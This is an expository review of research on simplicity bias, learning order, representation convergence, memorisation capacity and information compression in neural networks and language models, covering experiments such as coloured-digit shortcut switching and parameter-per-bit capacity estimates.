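In scenario A, colour is a shortcut. The best colour-based predictor uses 0.81 excess bits per image, the entropy of a 75:25 split, while a perfect shape-based predictor uses none. The shape of handwriting takes longer to learn, so the formula predicts that a network will rely on colour when trained on few images and on shape when trained on many.

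In scenario B, neither colour nor the watermark predicts the label alone. The environments are equally common, so each colour goes with each label half the time, and the watermark reveals only the environment. Together, colour and watermark determine every label, including the flipped ones, because Marty and colleagues coloured the digits after flipping the labels. A shape-based predictor needs 0.61 more bits per image. If memorising the watermarks took, say, 6,100 bits more than learning the shapes, memorising them would become worthwhile at 10,000 images.

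To measure the actual description lengths, the researchers trained networks on datasets with every feature shuffled except the one of interest. They retrained from scratch at a series of dataset sizes and took the area under the resulting loss curve, above the final loss, as L(model). They used the loss on new images from the original mixture as the code length per example. The candidates also included networks trained on only part of the data. These networks had shorter descriptions but predicted less well. For each N, the researchers predicted the candidate with the shortest total length.

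They then trained fresh networks on the original images, which contained all the features, and measured which features the networks relied on. They tested the networks on images in which only one feature correlated with the label. They also shuffled one feature at a time among the test images and recorded how much accuracy fell. If accuracy fell by 30 points when they shuffled colour and by 5 when they shuffled shape, for example, the network relied mainly on colour. The observed switch point was the dataset size at which shuffling one feature began to reduce accuracy more than shuffling the other.

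The networks switched features in the predicted order. In scenario A, they went from colour to shape. In scenario B, their reliance on shape peaked at intermediate dataset sizes, then declined as they came to rely on the watermark. Across all the settings Marty and colleagues tried, the predicted and observed switch points had a Pearson correlation of 0.976 and were also close in value.

Changing the task moved the switch points as the formula implies. When colour was a less reliable guide in scenario A, predicting from it took more excess bits, and the networks switched to shape earlier. Noisier digit labels in scenario B made the networks switch to the watermark earlier. Larger watermark banks delayed that switch, because more patterns take more bits to learn.

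The formula predicts an abrupt switch, but the networks changed gradually. Marty and colleagues' candidates each used a separate set of features, whereas a real network near the switch point can learn some of the complex feature and keep using the simple one. In the block example, suppose a third model judges texture only roughly and takes 2,000 bits, plus 0.05 excess bits per example. Its total is the lowest of the three between 36,000 and 100,000 examples, so two smaller switches replace the single one at 60,000. With many such intermediate models, the change would be gradual.

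The close match is good evidence that learning curves for separate features predict which one a network will use when they compete. It is weaker evidence that simplicity is an independent cause, because the lengths were measured with the same kind of network whose behaviour they were meant to predict. The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 256 units, because each point on a learning curve required training a new network from scratch, and they only labelled still images. A model that predicts a moving scene has to handle details that overlap and interact, such as position and velocity, and no comparable experiment has measured switch points for those.

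### How more data can help or harm

More data made the networks more reliable in scenario A, because they stopped depending on a colour rule that would fail if the mix of environments changed. In scenario B, it eventually made them less reliable, because they came to depend on watermarks that would be useless in a new environment. Marty and colleagues conclude that a task can have a range of dataset sizes within which a network uses the robust feature. With less data, the network uses a shortcut that takes fewer bits to encode, and with more, it uses a complex but fragile rule that predicts better.

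The same could happen to a world model trained on robot videos from two laboratories whose tables differ slightly in friction. If posters on the walls identify the laboratory, they help a little in predicting how far a block will slide. With a few hours of video, learning to recognise the posters would save too few bits to be worthwhile. With thousands of hours it might save enough, and the model would then make worse predictions in a third laboratory with other posters. In this situation a smaller dataset acts as regularisation, a restriction that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely.

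The kind of data added matters as well as the amount. Marty and colleagues note that more varied training environments make a shortcut less predictive, so the model switches to the robust feature earlier. More video from the same two laboratories would not make the posters any less useful.

Pretraining changes how many bits it takes to learn a feature. A network that has already learned to recognise shapes from other images needs fewer labelled digits to use them, so its learning curve falls sooner and the area under it is smaller. Marty and colleagues suggest that this is why pretrained networks can adopt complex features on small datasets, though they did not test this explanation. In a related argument about fine-tuning language models, Donoway and colleagues say that one or a few examples may be enough to select the right rule if it is already among a few that the model can apply.

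### Rules and lists in sequence models

Similar switches occur in transformers that learn from sequences. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) studies transformers trained on three kinds of task. In the simplest, there are D urns, each with its own mix of ball types. Each training sequence lists balls drawn from one urn, and the transformer predicts the next ball. It can use a general rule, which estimates the mix from the balls drawn so far, or memorise the D mixes and work out which urn the balls came from. Memorising the mixes gives better predictions on the training urns, but it takes more bits and doesn't help with a new urn.

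At intermediate values of D, the transformers started out close to the general rule and moved towards the list as training went on. Wurgaft and colleagues model the switch point as

N* = (C / (γ × ΔL))^(1/(1−α))

where C is the extra complexity of the list, ΔL is the loss it saves per example, and γ and α are constants fitted to the transformer. If γ is 1 and α is 0, this is the earlier crossover formula. A positive α means that evidence for the list builds up more slowly than the number of examples. At α = 0.5, for instance, doubling C quadruples N*. The model also predicts a smooth S-shaped change, which the transformers showed.

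Wurgaft and colleagues estimated complexity by running ordinary file compressors on the code and data for each strategy. This avoids a weakness of the digit experiment, because the estimate does not depend on how fast a transformer learns. However, they fitted three constants to the transformers' behaviour, whereas Marty and colleagues' predictions came directly from the measured lengths and losses. The fitted model's weight on the list correlated at 0.98 to 0.99 with how closely the transformers' outputs followed the list. Transformers with wider feedforward layers penalised complexity less and relied more on the list. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) attributes a similar change in regression tasks to a shifting trade-off between loss and complexity.

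In these tasks, a transformer predicts each example from the ones before it, as Alice and Bob do in prequential coding, but it uses its context instead of retraining. *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty et al., 2025) shows that the transformer's next-token loss is a prequential code length. Reducing that loss therefore reduces both the error and the complexity of the rule that the transformer infers from its context. The 2024 version of the paper adds that a complete code would also have to describe the learner itself, which the area under a learning curve leaves out.

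Enough training data can justify memorising the list of urns, because its length is fixed. When every new example needs its own entry, the list grows with the dataset, so more data can favour a general rule instead. A table of yes-or-no labels takes about 1 bit per example, so a 5,000-bit rule that predicts them all is shorter than the table after about 5,000 examples.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, found a threshold of this kind in networks that first memorise their training data and much later begin to generalise, a pattern called grokking. They compared solutions by the size of the weights needed to give confident answers, not by bits. Above a critical dataset size, generalising needed smaller weights than memorising. When they took networks that had already generalised and trained them further on much smaller datasets, the networks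 went back to memorising and did poorly on new examples. Near the critical size, one network ended up between memorising and generalising, with 83% accuracy on new examples.

Even a general rule takes more bits to state as data accumulate, because more examples justify stating its parameters more precisely. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) proves that for an ideal two-part code, this length grows roughly as λ log N, where N is the number of examples. λ measures how precisely a network's weights must be set to reach a given accuracy, so it depends on the architecture as well as the rule. If two models differ in λ by 100, the gap between their lengths is about 1,000 bits at a thousand examples and 2,000 at a million. Over the same range, the bits that the better predictor saves grow a thousandfold. Its savings therefore eventually exceed its extra length,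 though this takes more data than if the extra length were fixed.

The theorem describes the best available code and assumes that some setting of the weights matches the true probabilities exactly. Gradient descent does not compute description lengths, so the theorem does not explain why trained networks tend to behave as if it did. The explanation has to come from how training proceeds.

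## Why training finds simple features first

Researchers have proposed three mechanisms that could make trained networks favour simple features. Random weights produce a given simple function far more often than a given complex one. Gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step to lower the loss, learns strong patterns before weak ones. Once a network predicts well from an easy feature, little error remains to make it learn a harder one.

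### Random weights favour simple functions

A network's parameter-function map links each setting of its weights to the function the network computes with them. Many settings produce the same function, and some functions are produced by far more settings than others.

A single artificial neuron shows the effect. It takes two inputs, each +1 or −1, multiplies them by weights w₁ and w₂, adds a bias b and answers "yes" if the total is positive. If all three parameters come independently from the same bell curve centred on zero, the probabilities of four possible functions are:

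| Function | Probability |
|---|---|
| Always yes | 10.8% |
| Yes if the first input is +1 | 10.8% |
| Yes only if both inputs are +1 | 4.4% |
| Yes if the inputs differ | 0 |

The neuron copies its first input whenever w₁ is positive and outweighs w₂ and b combined. It outputs "yes" only for two +1s when all three parameters have the right sign and none outweighs the other two combined. The last function needs a larger network.

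Valle-Pérez and colleagues argued in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) that large networks have a similar bias. According to *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024), they estimated how often random weights that fit the training data would produce each function. These estimates correlated well with how often gradient training found that function.

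Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, measured the bias for functions that turn seven bits into one. Seven bits give 128 possible inputs and so 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, functions. The team drew 100 million random settings of a ten-layer network and recorded the function each one computed. They estimated a function's complexity K from how far a compression method could shorten its list of 128 answers. The probability of a function f fell roughly exponentially with complexity:

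P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where a and b are constants. The bias has to be this steep to matter, because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. In the standard network the two effects nearly cancelled, so random weights gave simple and complex functions about equally often, even though complex functions are vastly more numerous.

Mingard and colleagues then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs. About 2^64 functions fit such a training set perfectly, and a learner that picked one at random would do no better than chance on the other 64 inputs. The networks did much better than chance when the true function was simple.

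To test whether the bias was responsible, the researchers weakened it by drawing the starting weights from a wider distribution. The altered network still produced the simplest functions about 10^25 times as often as an average function, but that was not enough to offset the number of complex functions. After training, it typically settled on functions more complex than the target, and it made many more errors than the original network when the target was simple. Both networks did badly when the target was very complex. Because the experiment changed the strength of the bias, it is better evidence of a cause than the earlier correlation. It concerns only which function a network ends up with, so it does not explain why features appear in a particular order during training.

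### Strong patterns come first

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, explained an order of learning in a two-layer linear network, which multiplies its input by two weight matrices in turn. They split the correlation between inputs and outputs into independent patterns, or modes, each with a strength s. Let u be the amount of a mode that the network has learned, which starts near zero and ends at s. If the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance, and the starting weights are small and suitably aligned, then

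τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. From a starting value u₀, the network has learned half the mode at time

t = (τ / 2s) × ln(s/u₀ − 1)

so learning time is roughly proportional to 1/s. Suppose that in some video clips a mode for colour has strength 4 and a mode for speed has strength 1. With u₀ = 0.001 and τ = 100 passes through the data, the network has learned half of the colour mode after about 104 passes and half of the speed mode after about 345. At pass 104 it has learned less than 1% of the speed mode.

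The delay comes from having two layers. The amount learned is the product of two weights, one in each layer, and the gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight. So while both weights are tiny they grow slowly, at a rate set by s, and then they rise quickly. A one-layer network trained on the same data would learn all the modes at the same relative rate.

"Strong" in this theory means strongly correlated with the output across the whole dataset. A rule can be easy to state and still have a low s because it applies to few examples. Saxe and colleagues' formula also matched simulations that started from small random weights. It roughly matched a nonlinear network on the same task, although they expected that match to vary across tasks.

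*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) extends this account to several kinds of network. A saddle is a setting of the weights where the loss is flat but not at a minimum, like the top of a mountain pass. Training slows near a saddle, and the loss plateaus.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the best solution for a narrow network is also a flat point in every wider network of the same type, for example when the extra units have zero weights. They also prove that two units with identical weights receive identical gradients and stay identical, so a wide network can keep behaving like a narrower one. Starting from small weights, training can therefore approach a saddle where the network acts as if it had one unit, leave it by starting to use a second unit, and approach the next saddle. On this account, a simple solution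 is one that needs few units. This means few independent directions in a linear network, few bends in the function a ReLU network computes (ReLU units output zero for negative inputs), and few heads in an attention model.

The reason units come into use one at a time depends on the architecture. In linear networks, it happens because the modes differ in strength, as in the colour and speed example. In simplified attention models, the cause is that units start with different weights. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with the equation dv/dt = v², in which larger weights grow disproportionately faster. If one unit starts at 0.02 and another at 0.01, the first reaches 1 at time 49, when the second has reached only about 0.02.

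Simulations confirmed predictions based on this difference. Adding attention heads shortened the plateaus by bringing the largest starting weights closer together, while widening a linear network had little effect. Making all the modes equally strong removed every plateau except the first in the linear network, but only shortened the plateaus in the attention model.

Networks with large random starting weights generally do not learn in such stages, and networks with tanh units probably do not either. The analysis of training over time covers only two-layer networks, so the evidence for deeper ones comes from simulations. In the theory, a network with enough units also learns the weaker modes later, if it trains for long enough.

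### Gradient starvation

An easy feature can also stop a network from learning a harder one at all. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for cases where frequent features slow the learning of rare ones. In a yes-or-no classifier trained with cross-entropy, each example's contribution to the gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct answer. If an untrained network starts with p at about 0.5 and learns to use colour until p reaches 0.99, 1 − p falls from about 0.5 to 0.01. A shape feature that would have helped on the same examples then gets about a fiftieth of the gradient it got at the start.

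*Gradient Starvation* (2020) trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two classes of points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network used both coordinates and drew a curved boundary. When the points were shifted slightly to leave a narrow gap between the classes, the network relied on the horizontal coordinate and ignored the vertical one, so its boundary passed very close to some of the points. Training for longer, changing the optimiser and adding common forms of regularisation did not help.

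The paper defines starvation by its effect on the trained network. Let s_i be the strength of feature i and z_j* the trained network's response to feature j. Feature i starves feature j if

dz_j* / d(s_i²) < 0

which means that making i stronger leaves the network less responsive to j. The paper proves that this happens to the weaker of two features when they are coupled, meaning that the same examples contain both. The proof assumes a yes-or-no task and a network so wide that its output is approximately linear in its weights. The paper's remedy was to penalise large outputs, which keeps the network from becoming so confident on the basis of one feature. With this penalty, the network learned the curved boundary even when there was a gap.

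*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) examined datasets in which any one feature was enough to predict the label. Several types of network relied entirely on the simplest feature. Randomising that feature reduced their performance to chance, while randomising all the others together left it perfect.

Starvation is less severe when the easy feature sometimes gives the wrong answer. In Marty and colleagues' coloured-digit experiment, the images that broke the colour rule kept producing errors that the model could correct by using shape. The same reasoning suggests that a world model will learn little about a detail that almost always coincides with an easier one, unless its training data include enough cases where the two differ.

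### Learning order in language models

Language models also learn in a fairly consistent order. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with between 410 million and 13 billion parameters, using about 20 saved versions of each from the first trillion tokens of training. The tests included 53 simple tasks, such as copying a word or turning "run" into "running", and 38 composite tasks that chain simple ones together, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". A model was considered to have learned a task at the first saved version whose accuracy passed a fixed threshold, which was 80% in the main comparison.

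The models generally learned to copy first, then to change letter case, then to change word forms. Translation and other tasks that need knowledge came later, and many of the composite tasks came last. Across the 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation between learning orders averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Of 76 composite cases, 54 appeared no earlier than either component task, 19 appeared before one component, and 3 appeared before both.

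The agreement dropped substantially when Liu and colleagues instead counted a task as learned once a model reached a set fraction of its own best score. They argue that this measure is misleading, because a weak model can reach that threshold without being able to do the task. The study also doesn't separate simplicity from frequency. Copying is simple, but models also get constant practice at it from text, and the theory of strong modes would predict early learning for either reason.

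What a model learns first is only a rough guide to what its final layer keeps, because structure that appears early in training can disappear later. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained small transformers on 800 inputs. Each input had an identification number, a shade of red or blue, and a variety of one of four shapes. The transformers had to output one of eight labels, such as "red circle", and the labels did not indicate that a red circle was more similar to a red square than to a blue star. Early in training, the final layer still placed inputs closer together if they shared a colour or shape. After thousands more passes, the larger transformers had moved all eight classes closer to being equally far apart, though the shared structure could remain visible in earlier layers.

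### Simple features take up more of the representation

An easy feature can dominate a network's activations even when the network computes a hard feature equally well. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a four-layer network to compute two features of a list of 32 bits. The easy feature was the value of one bit, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other bits was odd. By the end of training, the network computed both perfectly on new inputs.

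The researchers then used each feature's value alone to predict the activations just before the output, and measured how much of the activations' variance this explained. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports over 50% for the easy feature and about 5% for the hard one. The easy feature's share kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while the network was improving fastest on the hard feature.

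Learning order explains part of the gap, which narrowed when the network learned the hard feature first. Another part exists because a network can compute a hard feature through several sets of intermediate steps. The gap vanished when the researchers trained the hard feature first and also counted all the variance due to the four relevant bits. They found similar biases in transformers and image networks, although some combinations of architecture, optimiser and task weakened or reversed them.

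This limits what we can learn about a world model from the variance of its activations. Principal component analysis, a common way to summarise activations, finds the directions along which they vary most. In the 32-bit network, the first two directions separated inputs by the easy feature and showed almost no trace of the hard one. A researcher who looked only at those directions would wrongly conclude that the network had discarded the hard feature, which it computes perfectly.

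Comparisons between networks can be misleading in the same way. Lampinen and colleagues found that a network trained on both the easy and hard features looked very similar to one trained on the easy feature alone and very different from one trained on the hard feature alone. Networks trained only on hard tasks sometimes resembled networks trained on easier tasks more than they resembled each other.

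### Whether different models keep the same things

If all networks are biased toward simple features, they might end up with similar representations of the world. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) proposes that increasingly capable models converge on a statistical model of the reality that produces their data. It suggests that this shared representation may be fairly simple, because the laws of nature are thought to be simple, and that simplicity bias would then help models find it. However, a function that is simple for a network need not be a simple law of physics. Some transformers trained on orbits predict them well without learning the law of gravity.

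In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on models that predict the next latent state in five simulated control tasks. Each model had a frozen image encoder and a six-layer transformer that learned the dynamics. The encoders were four sizes of DINOv2, which learns from unlabelled images; SigLIP, which learns to match images with captions; MAE, which learns to reconstruct images; and ResNet, an older convolutional network.

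To compare two models, the researchers took each situation, found its k nearest neighbours in each model's latent space, and calculated the share of neighbours the two lists had in common. If k is 10 and the lists share 6 situations, the score is 0.6. They used the smallest DINOv2 model as the reference because it planned best overall. Over ten passes through the data, the SigLIP and MAE models generally moved closer to it, but the ResNet model stayed far from it.

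The encoders were already somewhat similar to one another before training, but this did not explain the result. After one training pass, the dynamics models were usually less alike than the encoders. By the tenth pass they had often become more alike, though they did not generally become more like their own encoders. Training to predict the same world therefore seems to have created some of the similarity. With longer training, similarity rose, fell or levelled off depending on the model and the task.

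Li and colleagues also joined the first three layers of one dynamics model to the last three of another, training only small adapters to connect them. The combined models then planned routes in two tasks, with these success rates:

| First half | Second half | PointMaze | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| DINOv2 | MAE | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| SigLIP | MAE | 0.88 | 0.50 |
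| MAE | DINOv2 | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| MAE | SigLIP | 0.72 | 0.00 |

The halves were largely interchangeable in PointMaze, but in Wall, combinations that began with MAE almost always failed. The MAE model was the weakest of the three planners in Wall, and Li and colleagues suggest that an adapter cannot supply information the first half lacks.

These results support convergence only among similar models. All the dynamics models had the same architecture and learned the same tasks. The ResNet model differed from the others, but it was also the worst planner in most tasks, so the difference could be due to its encoder's architecture or its lower quality.

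The evidence for convergence in general depends on how one measures similarity. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that wider networks can score higher by chance, and that picking the best match among many layers inflates the scores of deeper networks. After correcting for both, it finds little evidence that models converge on the same overall geometry, though different models still place the same inputs as neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that the distances between neighbours are less consistent across models.

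The correction is disputed. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that applying it to the best match across layers can remove the trend towards a shared geometry, which leaves open whether the trend is real. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that the choice of test inputs also matters. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that similarity scores cannot establish that models represent the same reality, because the scores could reflect spurious correlations.

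Shared neighbours would also be weak evidence that two models keep the same details. If the easiest features account for most of the variance, they will largely determine which inputs are neighbours. Two models of a maze could share most neighbours because both encode the agent's position, even if only one encodes its velocity.

### Natural abstractions and hidden variables

The natural abstraction hypothesis, developed by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, is that small summaries can capture what matters about large systems, and that many different minds will learn to use the same summaries. For example, one can predict what a computer chip will do by tracking the voltages at various points and ignoring the individual electrons.

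Critics have objected that Wentworth's theorems concern infinite limits while real abstractions are finite, that the definitions depend on the variables used to describe the world, and that there have been few experiments. Wentworth agreed about the limits but argued that the local structure of physical causes strongly favours one choice of variables. The critics were not convinced, because physicists can reasonably describe a group of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's distance from it, which mixes variables from many places. Another objection is that a claim about what all minds learn needs a theory of learning, including how much data and computation each abstraction takes to learn.

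A 2025 theorem connects a specific simplicity bias to the recovery of hidden variables. The theorem models the world as hidden bits that the learner sees only in scrambled form, and measures a function's complexity by its degree. If each bit is +1 or −1, any function of the bits can be written as a sum of products, and the degree is the largest number of bits multiplied together in one product.

Suppose the hidden bits are z₁ and z₂ and the learner observes x₁ = z₁ and x₂ = z₁z₂. To output z₂, it must compute x₁x₂, which has degree 2 in the observations but degree 1 in the hidden bits. A learner that must output both z₁ and z₂, and is biased toward low degree, does best by representing the hidden bits. If it only had to output z₁z₂, it could use x₂ directly and would not need to separate z₁ from z₂.

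The theorem shows that a learner with this bias can recover the hidden variables from many tasks, even when some tasks are complicated functions of those variables. It assumes the preference for low degree and does not show that gradient descent has it. Recovery also depends on the architecture, so two networks trained on the same tasks could still represent different variables.

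## Limited capacity and forgetting in language models

A network can lack room for details that would improve its predictions. In a language model, capacity is limited both in the weights, which hold what the model has learned from its training data, and in the activations, which hold its latent state for the current text. Researchers have measured both capacities, but can infer little about one from the other.

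### How many bits a parameter can hold

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured the capacity of the weights in small transformers by training them on random strings (*How much do language models memorize?*). Each string had 64 tokens, each drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048, so a string carried 64 × log₂ 2,048 = 704 bits. Random strings have no patterns to learn, so if a trained model's probabilities encode a string in 4 bits, its weights must hold the other 700 bits.

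As the researchers added strings, the total number of memorised bits rose and then levelled off, and they took the highest total as the model's capacity. A model with 6.86 million parameters reached about 25 million bits, enough for about 36,000 complete strings. Capacity averaged 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights, so doubling the bits per weight raised it by only about 9%.

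Morris and colleagues estimate an overall capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with a billion parameters could memorise 3.6 billion bits, or 450 megabytes, while its 16-bit weights take up 2,000 megabytes. This is an extrapolation, because the models trained on random strings had at most 20 million parameters.

With real text, a model can also save bits by learning general patterns. Morris and colleagues therefore counted a passage as memorised only to the extent that the model encoded it in fewer bits than a reference model trained on much more text. Models memorised individual passages until the dataset outgrew their capacity. Beyond that point, memorisation fell and predictions on new text improved. One explanation is that a model that has reached its capacity has to share information between examples. This fits the earlier description-length argument that a general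 rule is shorter than a list that needs an entry for every new example.

Large models are far past this point. Morris and colleagues mention a Llama model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store about 0.002 bits per training token.

### Stored facts

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured facts instead of strings. They invented people and gave each one a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. There were 67,200 possible birth dates, so each date carried 16 bits. All of a person's attributes, including pronoun but not name, carried about 48 bits. They trained models on biographies that expressed these facts in varying sentences, then used each model's accuracy to calculate the fewest bits it could have stored.

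After 1,000 exposures to each fact, models of many sizes and shapes stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with a billion parameters would store 250 megabytes, or facts about roughly 40 million invented people.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) describes the 3.6-bit figure as a refinement of the 2-bit figure, but they measure different things. The 3.6-bit figure comes from random strings and counts every bit saved on an exact sequence, even if the model could not reproduce the whole string. For the 2-bit figure, Allen-Zhu and Li counted facts that a model had seen in many wordings and could use to answer questions such as when someone was born. Their models also had to learn the sentences around the facts.

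*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured a capacity of 0.78 bits per parameter with random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found up to 2.00 for LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained on top of a frozen model. It measured zero on some larger datasets because training ended before the adapter had learned any string well enough to count. Each of these figures is therefore a lower bound that depends on the task and the length of training.

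Language models also store less knowledge when each fact appears less often in training. With 100 exposures per fact instead of 1,000, Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored only 1 bit per parameter. When seven-eighths of the training tokens came from useless text, the capacity for useful facts at 100 exposures fell by a factor of 20. Putting a special token in front of the useful text reduced the loss to a factor of 2, so the models had room for facts that the useless text had kept them from storing.

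### Superposition

In a common account of how networks pack information together, a network represents properties, called features, as directions in its activations. An N-dimensional space has room for only N perpendicular directions. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

Suppose three features have directions 120° apart in a plane. The network reads each feature by taking the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction. If only feature A is present, at strength 1, the readings for A, B and C are 1, −½ and −½. Setting negative readings to zero gives the right answer. If A and B are both present at strength 1, each adds −½ to the other's reading, so both come out at ½ instead of 1. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together.

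Random directions overlap less in larger spaces. In N dimensions, two of them typically overlap by about 1/√N, which is 0.1 in 100 dimensions and 0.01 in 10,000. Interference from a single feature of strength 1 would therefore hide a feature of strength 0.05 in 100 dimensions but not in 10,000.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, use this idea to explain why models forget rare facts first. They assume that a fact's strength grows with its frequency f in the training data, and that a model can recall it only if

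f^β > 1/√N

where β is a constant. A smaller model has more interference, so its rarest facts fall below the threshold first. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) gives two reasons why rare facts would be weaker. The average gradient from a fact is proportional to its frequency, and a model can often get a lower loss on a rare fact by predicting a common, generic continuation.

To test their account, Smith and colleagues asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked the answers automatically. For 16 models from four families, they fitted the formula

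quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S + constant)

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of publications on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The formula explained 60% of the variance. By its coefficients, a model with a tenth of the parameters would need a topic with more than a thousand times as many publications to do equally well.

The correct references from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. The smallest Llama model retained the format of a reference but few actual references. Eight of its nine political science references were to the same 1971 book, with different years.

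These results are good evidence that models lose rare facts first, but weaker evidence that superposition is the cause, since other mechanisms could produce the same curve. Smith and colleagues also had no access to the training data, so they used publication counts as a stand-in for frequency.

### Missing facts and facts that are hard to recall

A model that fails to produce a fact may still have stored it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested storage and recall separately, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave a model the original text up to the fact and asked it to complete the statement or answer a question. To test recall, they asked about the fact without that text, in two wordings and in both directions. For example, they asked where the band Oasis first played, and also which band played its first show at that club.

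| Gemini 3 Pro | Popular facts | Rare facts |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Recalled, if stored | 84.6% | 63.3% |

Rarity therefore affected recall much more than storage in this model. When reasoning models were allowed to reason before answering, they recalled 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. Small models more often lacked the fact altogether. The 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 failed the storage test on 85% of facts, and the 27-billion-parameter version failed on 23%.

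This complicates Smith and colleagues' result, because asking a model for references cannot show whether it lacks a fact or has trouble recalling it. The storage test also has a weakness, since the surrounding text may help a model guess. Even the "rare" facts come from Wikipedia, so they are probably easier to store than the details of an obscure paper.

### What pruning and quantisation remove

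One way to shrink a trained model is quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models with 8-bit weights still held 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, but those with 4-bit weights held only 0.7. The survey *Efficient Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern for reasoning, with almost no loss at 8 bits but a significant loss at 4, especially on complex tasks.

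Pruning removes weights or larger parts of a network. In *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026), removing about 43% of the weights of Qwen3-8B in two standard patterns cut its accuracy on factual questions from 51% to about 1% or less. On MMLU, a broad four-choice test where guessing would score 25%, accuracy fell from 77% to 31% with one pattern and 36% with the other. When a language-model agent guided the pruning, the model lost about as many weights but still scored 25% on the factual questions and 57% on MMLU, so the loss in accuracy depends heavily on which weights are removed.

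The evidence on how pruning affects reasoning is mixed. *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models* (2025) found that reasoning tasks withstood pruning better than language modelling did, while the studies in the *Efficient Reasoning Models* survey found that aggressive pruning made reasoning collapse. The two sources cover different models and tasks, so it is too early to rank in general which abilities pruning removes first.

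Language models can lose verbatim memories without much harm to their general ability. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) removed attention heads that contributed little to a language task, and the models reproduced far fewer training passages while predicting text about as well as before. In GPT-2 XL, removing heads at random left fewer memorised passages than the targeted method (330 versus 473), but it raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 10 to 147.

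### The dispute over compression phases

The latent state might also lose information during training. In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) trained small networks to classify 4,096 patterns of 12 bits. They tracked how much information each layer held about the input and about the label, the two quantities in the information bottleneck. Both rose at first, but information about the input then fell for most of training. They attributed this fall to the randomness of gradient descent on small batches, and believed that the fall largely explained why networks do well on new examples.

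Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, argued that the compression came mainly from the choice of activation function and the method used to measure information. The original networks used tanh units, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1, and these outputs were sorted into 30 bins to measure information. When the weights are small, the outputs for different inputs are spread across many bins. As the weights grow, nearly all outputs fall in the two end bins, near −1 and 1, which leaves about 1 bit of information. With ReLU units, whose outputs have no upper limit, information about the input kept rising.

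The bins matter because a network without noise generally gives different inputs at least slightly different activations, so the exact information in a continuous activation is infinite, and any finite figure depends on how finely one measures. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues also found compression in networks trained without random batches, and found networks that did well on new examples without compressing. When part of the input was irrelevant to the task, networks compressed that part while learning the task, not in a later phase.

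Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019) replied in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, using measurements that adapt to each network's range of activations. They found compression in some networks whose units do not saturate, though its extent varied with the activation function. The two phases were therefore neither universal nor purely a result of tanh.

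### Compression in large language models

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Is Forgetting*, looked for the same phases in language models with up to 32 billion parameters. Sorting every dimension into bins would take too much memory at that scale, so they used soft assignment instead. They scaled each activation vector to length 1 and chose 100 random reference points on the unit sphere. They then divided each vector's weight among the points, giving more to those closest in direction.

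Averaging over all tokens gives a probability distribution over the 100 points. Its entropy H(Z) measures how widely a layer spreads its activations. Conklin and colleagues divided this by the highest possible entropy and averaged over the layers. They then repeated the calculation for tokens that shared a label x:

I(X;Z) = H(Z) − Σ P(x) H(Z | x)

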